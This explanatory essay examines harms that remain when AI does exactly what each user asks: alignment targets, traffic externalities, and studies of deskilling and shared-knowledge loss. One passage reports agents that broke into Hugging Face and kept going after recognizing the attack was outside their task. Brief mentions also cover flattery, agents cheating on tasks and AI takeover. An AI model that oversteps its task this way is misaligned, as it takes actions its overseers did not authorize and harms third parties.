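# Harms that remain when AI does exactly what each user asks

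## What it means for an AI to do exactly what each user asks

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people want it to. Most research on it deals with failures, such as a chatbot that invents a fact, an agent that cheats on its task, or a future system that works against the people who built it. Some harms would remain even if all those failures stopped. A student whose assistant writes every essay well may never learn to write one herself. Thousands of employers who screen applicants with the same model may all reject the same person. In both cases the AI does what its users ask, but nobody asked for the result. Whether such harms count as alignment failures depends on whom and what an AI should align with.

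### Principals and targets

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. An operator deploys the AI in a product, and a user gives it requests. A developer who builds an app for her own use is both, but when the operator and user are different people, their wishes can conflict. For example, an airline might tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss current weather, even if asked. According to the document, Claude should comply because the airline plausibly wants to avoid seeming to predict flight delays, so a passenger who asks about the weather won't get an answer.

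Even an AI with only one user could align with several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguished six targets, which range roughly from the words of a request to morality. Suppose a history student types, "Write me a 1,500-word essay on the causes of the First World War."

| Target | The AI does | What the student gets |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | 1,500 words on the causes of the war |
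| Expressed intentions | what she means by the request | an essay that answers her tutor's question and draws on the course reading |
| Revealed preferences | what her behavior shows she prefers | a finished essay with no explanations, because she always asks the night before and never reads them |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | an outline and comments on her own draft, because a handwritten exam is coming in June |
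| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for her | practice in arguing from evidence, whether or not she feels like it |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | help that is also fair to classmates who wrote their own essays |

Gabriel moves from each target to the next because each one still allows bad outcomes. Literal obedience gave King Midas a touch that turned everything to gold, and it gave researchers an agent that circled collecting points in a computer boat race it was supposed to win. Intentions can be misinformed or cruel. Revealed preferences are hard to infer, since many different goals fit the same behavior, and people choose things that harm them because they are ignorant, addicted or give little weight to the future. Full information does not solve the problem either. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a perfectly informed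 and rational person may still pursue any end, so the student may know all about the exam and want the essay anyway. A person's interests may include stealing. Only the last target deals with that directly, and it raises the question of whose values count. Each successive target also moves the decision further from the person who typed the request.

A second definition of alignment can apply at more than one rung of this ladder. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in 2018 and called it intent alignment in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. By this definition, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. The definition concerns the AI's motive, not its competence. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it honestly believes she likes apples. Christiano concedes that "what the principal wants" is unclear. The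 student, for example, wants an essay by morning and a degree, and she may also want to be someone who writes well. An intent-aligned assistant would have to judge which of these she wants from it tonight, or ask her.

### The obedience test

Developers already want AI to do more than follow instructions. OpenAI wrote in its October 29, 2026 post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that its models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Askell and colleagues want Claude to attend to a user's final goals and long-term flourishing as well as her immediate desires.

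Instruction alignment, in which the AI does exactly what its user asks at that moment, is therefore a simplifying assumption, not a forecast. It is useful because it sets malfunction aside. The AI reads requests as a sensible listener would, rather than literally. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and may well want several to choose from. The assumption is stronger than intent alignment in that the AI never misunderstands or gets the answer wrong, but narrower in that the AI does not consider what else the user may want beyond the request.

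Under this assumption, we can test any harm that people attribute to AI by asking whether it would still occur if every response were what the user asked for. Harm from errors would not, because someone who asks for the right dose of a medicine and gets the wrong one did not get what she asked for. Nor would harm from deception or from agents that exceed their instructions. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Drawing on an investigation by the evaluator METR, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts that the agents recognized the attack was outside the intended task but continued. Such incidents matter a great deal, but this one would not have happened if the agents had done only what they were asked to do.

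If an experiment finds that people do worse at some task after a month with a chatbot, part of the loss may come from the chatbot's wrong answers. Subtracting that part leaves the harm that a perfect chatbot would still cause.

Malicious use, by contrast, passes the test, because a perfectly obedient AI would still help a fraudster. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on the competing meanings of "alignment", defines malicious use as undesirable behavior that arises when powerful or malicious actors use AI systems to accomplish their chosen ends. Excluding such cases requires a further condition, that the user is not aiming at the harm. There is a practical reason to add it, which is that developers can train models to refuse malicious requests. *Positive Alignment* (2026) puts the refusal rate for harmful requests at more than 97 percent in contemporary models, up from almost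 zero in the first large language models. Refusal does not prevent harms from requests that give no sign of trouble, such as a request for an essay or a route to work.

Flattery is harder to classify. If a user asks for an honest opinion of his poems and the AI praises them falsely, it has disobeyed him. If he says that he has had a bad week and wants to hear only what is good about them, then praise is what he asked for, and any resulting harm occurs even though the AI obeyed him. He may, for example, send the poems to a publisher too early. Many real cases lie somewhere between. The user asks for feedback, hopes for praise, and rates the flattering answer higher, so the flattery goes against his words but fits his revealed preferences.

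Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid sycophancy that is not in the person's genuine interest, and they accept only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Both standards go beyond what the user asks for, so a merely obedient AI could not apply them. Under the assumption of obedience, only what the user puts into words counts as a request. This includes a standing instruction to be encouraging, but not an unvoiced hope or a good rating afterwards. The drawback of this definition is that it excludes flattery that users enjoyed but did not ask for, however much harm it did.

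### Three routes to harm

A harm can pass the test because it reaches the user only later. The student gets each essay she asks for, and each saves her an evening. The loss appears in June, when she has to write one by hand. No single request caused it, and asking for one more essay was never obviously foolish. Losing an ability is a harm only if the person would have chosen to keep it or turns out to need it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, as Askell and colleagues point out, and most people are content never to have learned to shoe a horse.

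The harm can also fall on other people. Economists call this an externality, an effect of one person's choice on others that the person has no reason to consider. Großmann describes a case in which nobody has bad intentions. People could always file hundreds of comments or applications with a public body, but the labor it took kept the numbers down, and institutions came to rely on that limit without planning to. AI removes most of the labor. Every applicant gets a well-written submission, and the office that has to read them all can no longer keep up. An applicant who held back for the sake of the office would only put her own case at a disadvantage.

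The remaining route is less visible because the service changes the standard by which the user judges it. A person who has read mostly AI-written prose for three years may come to think that good prose sounds like that, and will then ask for more of it and be satisfied. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for the way an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values people later use to evaluate it. Gabriel makes the related point that people who have had few opportunities may come to want little, so satisfying their wants does not show that they are doing well. User surveys have the same problem. High satisfaction may mean that the AI serves people well or that they have adjusted to what it gives them, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

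### Pigou's two roads

The case in which harm falls on other people has an exact model. The British economist Arthur Pigou described a version of it in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from one town to another each morning. Road A is long and wide and always takes 60 minutes. Road B is short and narrow, and takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so 30 minutes when half use it and 60 when all do.

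Every driver tells their own AI agent to find the fastest route. Road B never takes longer than A, and it is faster whenever any drivers are on A. So every agent picks B, and all 1,000 drivers take 60 minutes.

Now send half of them down each road. Those on A still take 60 minutes, those on B take 30, and the average is 45. Nobody is slower than before, and 500 people save half an hour. If the drivers took turns, every one of them would average 45 minutes. No other split does better. With a share x of the drivers on B, the average time in minutes is

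x · 60x + (1 − x) · 60 = 60(1 − x + x²),

which is lowest when x is one half.

The agents miss this arrangement because each one ignores how its driver's route affects everyone else. If everyone is on B and one driver moves to A, her own trip still takes 60 minutes, but the other 999 drivers each arrive 3.6 seconds sooner, which saves them almost exactly an hour in total. Neither she nor an agent that serves only her has a reason to count that hour. The even split also wouldn't last if someone set it up. Any driver on A who asked for the fastest route would switch to B and cut her trip to about half an hour, and the next driver who asked would switch too.

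The standard measure of such losses is the price of anarchy, the ratio between the best total outcome and the worst one that arises when each party pursues its own goal. When lower numbers are better, as with travel time, the worst outcome is divided by the best. Here the ratio is 60 divided by 45, or 4/3, so the drivers spend a third more time on the road than they need to. The ratio depends on how sharply crowding slows the road. If B's time rose with the fourth power of the share of drivers on it, every agent would still choose B and every trip would still take 60 minutes. The best split, with about 67 percent of the drivers on B, would average 28 minutes, so the price of anarchy would exceed 2, and it would grow without limit as the curve became steeper.

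A toll, a rule or an agreement that covers all the drivers would help. Better agents would not, since each already gives its driver the right answer. Moving the agents up most of Gabriel's ladder would not help either. A driver who knows everything about the traffic still does best on B, so an AI that followed her informed preferences would send her there too.

The example shows that perfect obedience to each person can leave a group worse off than it needs to be. How much of real AI use has this effect is an empirical question. Much of it probably does not. When an assistant translates a letter from someone's grandmother, for example, other users are no worse off.

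### From single systems to whole societies

Alignment research was late to consider AI systems with many users. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observed that the field tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator, and Gabriel's own ladder deals mainly with one person and one agent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explicitly raised the question of whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of others. It noted that models can satisfy their users' preferences and still harm society, and gave the example of the pursuit of "engagement" online and the misinformation that spread with it.

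The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that giving everyone a system aligned with them increases each person's power to act but does not by itself make society healthier or better able to survive. It may do the reverse, because the systems make the world harder for people to follow and come into conflict over whether each other's actions are fair. This is close to what others call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions. Critch does not think that aligning the systems more closely with their users would solve the problem. He wants systems that fit into a society, meaning that outsiders can see what they do and tell that it is beneficial and fair.

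One reply to Critch is that an AI that represents its user well could also help her understand how society works and repair it, which would reduce the problem to aligning one system with one person. Critch grants that a sufficiently well-aligned system might reshape itself to suit society, but he thinks it is reckless to build systems that don't fit it and hope they will adapt. Pigou's traffic example partly supports him. Even if an agent explains the traffic jam perfectly to its driver, she still needs the agreement of the other 999 drivers to fix it. The reply is stronger if agents can easily reach such agreements for their users, which would shrink many problems of this kind. But someone has to ask the agents to do this, and a user who says "find me the fastest route" has not asked her agent to negotiate with other drivers.

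None of this makes alignment with individuals dispensable. *Positive Alignment*, which argues for aiming AI at human flourishing, still treats intent alignment as a necessary building block, on the ground that people who cannot get AI to follow their intentions are unlikely to get it to serve anything more complex. The dispute is over how much else there is to do, and the word "alignment" tends to hide it. Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit, counted six separate problems that people call "the alignment problem":

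- preventing a takeover by AI agents that develop their own aims
- making AI's reasoning intelligible to people
- getting AI to solve problems as specified
- ensuring that AI enhances human agency and does not erode it
- teaching advanced agents what humans value
- ensuring good systemic and long-term outcomes

Perfect obedience would solve the problem of getting AI to do as specified and rule out a takeover that no user had asked for. It would leave questions about human agency and long-term outcomes unresolved. Grietzer complains that people who speak of a single alignment problem assume, often without saying so, that solving whichever of these problems they favor will also solve the others.

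Jha, who inspired that essay, and colleagues later sorted the meanings into three ideals. Under the first, task reliability, an AI is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. Under the second, it is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the world, which is the worry about takeover. Under the third, social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. A perfectly obedient AI meets the first ideal but can still fail the third. Their main claim is that work on one ideal can set back another. For example, stopping models from making things up reduces misinformation but also makes them more competent, and so more dangerous if their aims are bad.

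In November 2026, Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, turned these doubts into a general thesis that alignment does not compose. A group of individually aligned systems may behave badly, and an aligned group may still do harm once it interacts with human institutions and incentives, so developers would have to establish alignment afresh at every level. He cites experiments with groups of AI agents in support, but he also says that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The experiments therefore cannot show by themselves that the fault lies in the interaction rather than in the agents. Pigou's example avoids this problem because its agents are perfectly aligned by construction, but it does not show how large the effect is elsewhere.

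Großmann also warns against calling every bad outcome "misalignment". Nobody can observe an intention directly. If people decide what was intended only after seeing the result, they can describe almost any harm as unintended, and no evidence could show that a system had been aligned. He imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, it would have been aligned. If Transformers caused great harm decades later, a test based on outcomes would reclassify the AI as misaligned. Großmann prefers the standard in negligence law, which judges an act by what a person could have known beforehand.

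On that approach, the student's assistant was aligned with her instructions, even though she still cannot write an essay. Großmann's objection counts against social judiciousness if people decide which trends are undesirable only after seeing them, but not against a social standard stated in advance. For example, a city could set a target of 45 minutes for the average commute its route-finding agents should achieve, then check the result as easily as a driver can check her own commute.

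## How AI assistance erodes the skills of the person it helps

Deskilling happens when a person loses an ability, or never acquires it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. One example is the student who leaves her essays to an assistant and then struggles in a handwritten exam. Deskilling starts with cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool. People have long done this with shopping lists and calculators, usually to their benefit, so the question is when it deprives them of an ability they need.

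### Effort that was also practice

Writing an essay trains the writer. A person who has an assistant write it gets the essay without the practice. The loss becomes apparent only when the assistant is unavailable or makes a mistake that the person can no longer catch.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the problem in symbols. Y is the work a person produces with the tool. K₀ is what she can do without it at the start, and K₁ is what she can do without it after a period of use, including on new problems and after a delay. What she has learned is

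ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

and Y reveals little about it. Yet companies that track how people use AI see Y and have no measure of ΔK. Psychologists also have a reason to expect the two to come apart. Recalling a fact unaided, noticing an error and correcting it all feel like struggle, and practice that includes them often produces more lasting learning than practice that goes smoothly. The psychologists' term is "desirable difficulties". An assistant that removes every difficulty removes these too.

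A doctor who relies on AI may get worse at something she used to do well. A trainee may improve, but less than she would have on her own, and nobody can detect the difference without a comparison group. Yuhe Ke and colleagues, writing about medical education in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, call this never-skilling. Someone may also keep a skill but give up sooner on hard problems.

### Skills that never form

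The evidence is strongest for novices. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial run in a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes practiced math in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of the answer. The rest had no AI.

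GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. On the exam that followed, which students took without the chatbots, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than students who had practiced without AI. The GPT Tutor group showed no detectable loss, but it also did no better than the students who had practiced without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Some of the GPT Base group's loss may come from GPT-4's mistakes, which a perfect chatbot would not make.

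Adults with jobs and experience show the same pattern. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. All had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and a random half had an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Relative to the spread of scores within the groups, this is a large difference (0.74 standard deviations), though a sample of 52 is too small to estimate it precisely. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 and 67 percent, a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is only about 15.

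The assisted programmers learned less and, on average, did not finish significantly faster. The gap between the groups was widest in debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin attribute much of the unassisted group's advantage to that.

In an experiment with 55 students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that those who used AI remembered less of the code they submitted. The AI group spent about six minutes on the third task, while the others spent more than eleven. Straight afterwards, 48 percent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of code they had just submitted, compared with 85 percent of the unassisted students. At a later test, 41 percent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the unassisted students. The AI group also did worse on the retention quiz as a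 whole both times.

### A skill that may fade

Researchers need to study experts to find out whether people lose abilities they already have. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

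The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways that were not recorded. Even when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that something besides unaided skill had changed.

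A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9 percent of patients before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI were about the same. Among experienced doctors, the rate barely changed. It was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

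The Norwegian doctors had no AI in the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had not lost their skill, though their patients would be no better off. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they were used to having help, which is close to what Budzyń and colleagues suspect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, so the evidence that AI makes experts worse is much weaker than the evidence that it keeps novices from learning.

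### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also become less willing to try. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomized experiments and analyzed the results of 1,058. One group did fraction problems or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked alone. In the fraction experiments, the assistant had each problem and its solution in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" immediately got the correct one. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and both groups got the same three additional problems, any of which they could skip without penalty.

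| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could solve three by asking the AI. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. The second experiment avoided this bias by using a pretest without AI, and the effect on solving fell from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. For reading, the difference in skipping was significant, but Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given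 in under five seconds as a skip.

In all three experiments, about half of the gap in solving comes from extra skipping and the rest from wrong answers. Ten minutes is too short for people to forget fractions, but the control group had just spent that time practicing, which alone could explain some of the difference.

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people give up. Once an AI has finished a task in seconds, doing it by hand feels slower and harder, which makes it more tempting to ask for help again. People who never work alone also don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has much support from the experiments, since the researchers tested people immediately and cannot tell whether the reluctance lasted an hour. The AI had the solutions to the fraction problems, so bad answers did not cause the reluctance there, and a perfectly obedient assistant would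 have had the same effect.

### Assistance that teaches

Some people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool they liked, including an ordinary ChatGPT account with no guardrails. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group averaged 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3 percent. A week later, it was still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead and also wrote better essays unaided.

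Workers can also learn from AI on the job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. With it, they resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and the less experienced agents improved most. According to Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the paper, the agents' learning showed even during outages, when they had to work without the assistant. The suggested replies may serve as worked examples, so that an agent who has read a good answer to a billing complaint many times can later give it herself.

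Purpose-built tutors have done well too. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class. Among 334 university students preparing for an economics exam, Fischer, Rau and Rilke found that access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations over the textbook alone, according to 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*.

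Other studies have found no detectable loss of skill. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who trained with an AI code generator scored 61.3 percent on writing code a day later, compared with 62.9 percent for those who trained without it.

### Who does the thinking

What people ask the AI to do explains more of the split than subject matter does, since programming, for one, appears on both sides. Contractor and Reyes read their students' chat logs and found that 61 percent of AI users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while 9 percent had it do the work for them and 27 percent did both. The students who delegated handed in better essays while using AI, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when they worked without it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who asked for answers later solved 65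 percent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their programmers and sorted them more finely:

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 | 35% |
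| Had the AI debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Got code first, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The programmers in the last row delegated the coding as completely as those in the top row, but then spent four or five more minutes on questions and scored more than twice as high.

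These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. This problem is clear in Liu and colleagues' data, where participants who had the AI available but never used it solved 89 percent of the final problems, against 77 percent for a control group that had no AI. Ignoring an assistant can hardly teach more than not having one, so the two groups must already have differed, even though the pretest had shown no significant difference. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked.

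Experiments in which the researchers choose the kind of help avoid that difficulty. Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots that differed only in their instructions, and only the one that gave answers caused a detectable loss. Fan describes a trial with 968 people in which Kumar and colleagues had participants practice empathic conversation while an AI assessed and guided their attempts. The participants improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. But more effort is not always better. When Alsaiari and colleagues varied the feedback that 329 students received over a semester, students who got only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those who got direct advice. Fan also cautions that all of these trials assigned people an interface, and that nobody has yet randomly assigned how much of the thinking a person does.

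What people do with the time they save probably matters too. Contractor and Reyes fixed the length of the study period, and their students wrote less and read more. Outside a laboratory, a student who finishes early can stop studying. How much a person already knows probably also matters. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, perhaps because a senior lawyer can tell why a suggested clause is better than her own.

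When an assistant does exactly what students ask, the harm to their skills depends on whether they ask for an explanation or a solution. GPT Tutor protected students by not doing exactly what they asked. When a student asked for the answer, it gave a hint, as the adults who set it up had intended.

### Effects over months

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and few researchers tested people again more than a week later. One exception was Barcaui, who gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test after 45 days. Fan reports that those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

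Strömberg and colleagues followed pupils for much longer, combining 30 months of homework records and closed-book exam results for 26,811 Chinese secondary school pupils with a survey of when each had started to use AI. Six months after a pupil started, homework scores were 18 percent higher and the time per assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, but monthly exam scores were 20 percent lower. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 24 and 18 percent. The full drop took about two years to appear, so if these results are right, short experiments miss much of the damage.

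Wrong answers from the AI can explain little of the learning loss, because leading Chinese models already got around 90 percent of similar homework and practice questions right. The losses were concentrated among the roughly four in five AI users who finished homework so quickly and scored so well that they had probably handed it to the AI. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 percent, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30 percent.

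The study was observational, and pupils decided for themselves when to start using AI. Strömberg and colleagues assume that without AI the users' scores would have moved in parallel with those of pupils who never took it up. That assumption would fail for a teenager who turned to AI because he was losing interest in school, since his grades might have fallen anyway. The drop in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for education. The researchers explain that averaging across subjects narrows the spread of scores. By the usual measure, they say, the effect is about half as large, which is still large. They also found that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

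*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Practice that showed signs of heavy AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users of the site, but not among those on the rosters of elite competitions. The programmers again chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the difference may have other causes. Fan concludes that no study so far supports a claim about whole populations in either direction, because the trials that can identify causes are small and the companies with millions of users don't measure what those users can do without AI.

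### Stars and satellites

Even a permanent loss of skill need not be a harm. Sailors once found their position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon. Most drivers with satellite navigation can't do this and are no worse off. The receiver nearly always works, and when it doesn't, they can follow road signs home with a short delay. Few of them ever wanted the skill for its own sake, and nothing else they want to learn depends on it.

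The conclusion changes when any of these conditions fails. A captain in mid-ocean has no road signs to follow if the receiver fails, so a navy that fears jamming has good reason to train some officers to use a sextant. A community may need a few people to keep a skill that most can drop. An amateur sailor may just love finding her way by the stars. The receiver that makes star navigation unnecessary may also leave a driver with no idea how her own town is laid out, which she could well regret.

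An AI that carried out every request without mistakes would remove one of the usual reasons to keep a skill. Shen and Tamkin worry about debugging because someone has to catch the AI's errors. If there were none, the gap they found in debugging, the widest in their study, would matter much less. But the assistant could still be unavailable because of an outage, an exam rule or a bill the user can't pay. Whether delegating is worthwhile then depends on how often that will happen and how hard the skill is to relearn. Skill also helps people know what to ask for, and an AI that only carries out requests can't help with one the user never thinks to make.

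Some skills are also needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues concede that a calculator can handle fractions, but they argue that children need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra. AI can do algebra too, so an adult who has no use for either skill loses little by not learning them, but a twelve-year-old would be closing off subjects before she knows whether she wants them. If the loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues measured turned out to last, it would be more serious than the loss of any single technique, because persistence is useful for learning almost anything and no tool can supply it.

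The loss of skill may also harm patients, who did not choose the tool. If the Polish result reflects the doctors' performance, then on days without AI they missed an adenoma in about 6 of every 100 patients that they would once have found.

When the loss falls on the user alone, it matters whether she knew what she was giving up. Evidence on whether users know this is mixed. Students who used AI in the Turkish trial overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had used AI judged its effect on their scores quite accurately, and in Shen and Tamkin's, the assisted programmers reported learning less than the others did. A programmer who knows she is learning less, but pastes in the code and never uses the library again, has made a reasonable choice. A thirteen-year-old who has AI do her homework every evening for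 two years is much less able to judge what she will need.

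## How individual reliance on AI depletes shared knowledge

When people work something out for themselves, others often benefit too. A software engineer who spends an afternoon tracking down a rare bug mainly wants her own program to work. But she may also post the cause and the fix on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, where others will find them for years. If an AI fixes the bug in a minute, she still gets a working program but has nothing to post.

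One missing post hardly matters, but in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), MIT researchers Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar modeled mathematically what happens when everyone has less to post. In their model, a community can lose most or all of its shared knowledge even when each member receives accurate advice. The model is purely theoretical, so it shows how such a loss could happen, not that it is happening.

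### Two kinds of knowledge

Everyone in the model needs two kinds of knowledge. One is general knowledge that is useful to the whole community, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. The other is knowledge of the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms or one investor's tolerance for risk. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge to interpret it, just as a doctor who has recorded every symptom still can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

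Each person makes a numerical guess about both and succeeds if she lands within one unit of the truth. The quality of a guess is its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If a guess has precision p, the chance that it is close enough is

G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives a chance of about 68 percent, and a precision of 4 gives about 95 percent. The slope of G, written g(p), measures how much a little more precision would help, and it falls as p rises.

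A person who puts in the effort to learn something herself finds out about her own case and also adds a little to the common pool of general knowledge, while a person who takes AI advice learns about her own case without adding to that pool.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | stock of general knowledge, measured as the precision of what the community knows | 4 |
| e | effort a person puts into learning | she chooses it |
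| τA | precision of the AI's advice about her case | 0 or 3 |
| σ² | variance of people's cases, or how much they differ | 1 |
| λI | precision about her own case from one unit of effort | 1 |
| λG | precision that one unit of effort adds to the common pool | λG·I = 10 |
| I | size of the group that pools its knowledge | λG·I = 10 |
| Σ² | variance of the change in the general truth from one period to the next | 0.2 |
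| α | how steeply the cost of effort, e^α/α, rises (always above 1) | 2 |
| ΔX | extra value of getting her own case right when the general part is right | 1 |

ΔX is a fixed number, not a change in X, and the I in λI is only a label for "individual". A person works until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings her:

ΔX · G(X) · λI · g(1/σ² + λI·e + τA) = e^(α−1).

The left side is the benefit and the right side is the cost. The AI's precision appears alongside her own inside the brackets, so better advice lowers g and she works less. General knowledge instead multiplies the whole benefit, so people who inherit more of it have more reason to study their own case.

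The stock in the next period, X′, is

X′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λG·I·e)).

Everyone's small contributions add λG·I·e to the stock of knowledge. The world then changes, for example through new diseases and financial products, and part of the old knowledge becomes obsolete (Σ²). AI does not appear in this equation and affects the stock only by changing e.

### A worked example

With the values in the table, G(X) is about 0.954 and the right side of the effort condition is e. Without AI, the condition is 0.954 · g(1 + e) = e, which gives an effort of about 0.19. With an AI of precision 3, the condition is 0.954 · g(4 + e) = e, and effort drops to about 0.025. She puts in 87 percent less effort, but her chance of getting her own case right rises from about 0.73 to 0.96.

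Without AI, contributions to the pool total 1.92, and the next stock is 1/(0.2 + 1/5.92), or about 2.71. With AI, contributions total 0.25, and the next stock is 1/(0.2 + 1/4.25), or about 2.30. The stock falls from 4 in both cases because 4 is more than this community can maintain, but it falls further with AI.

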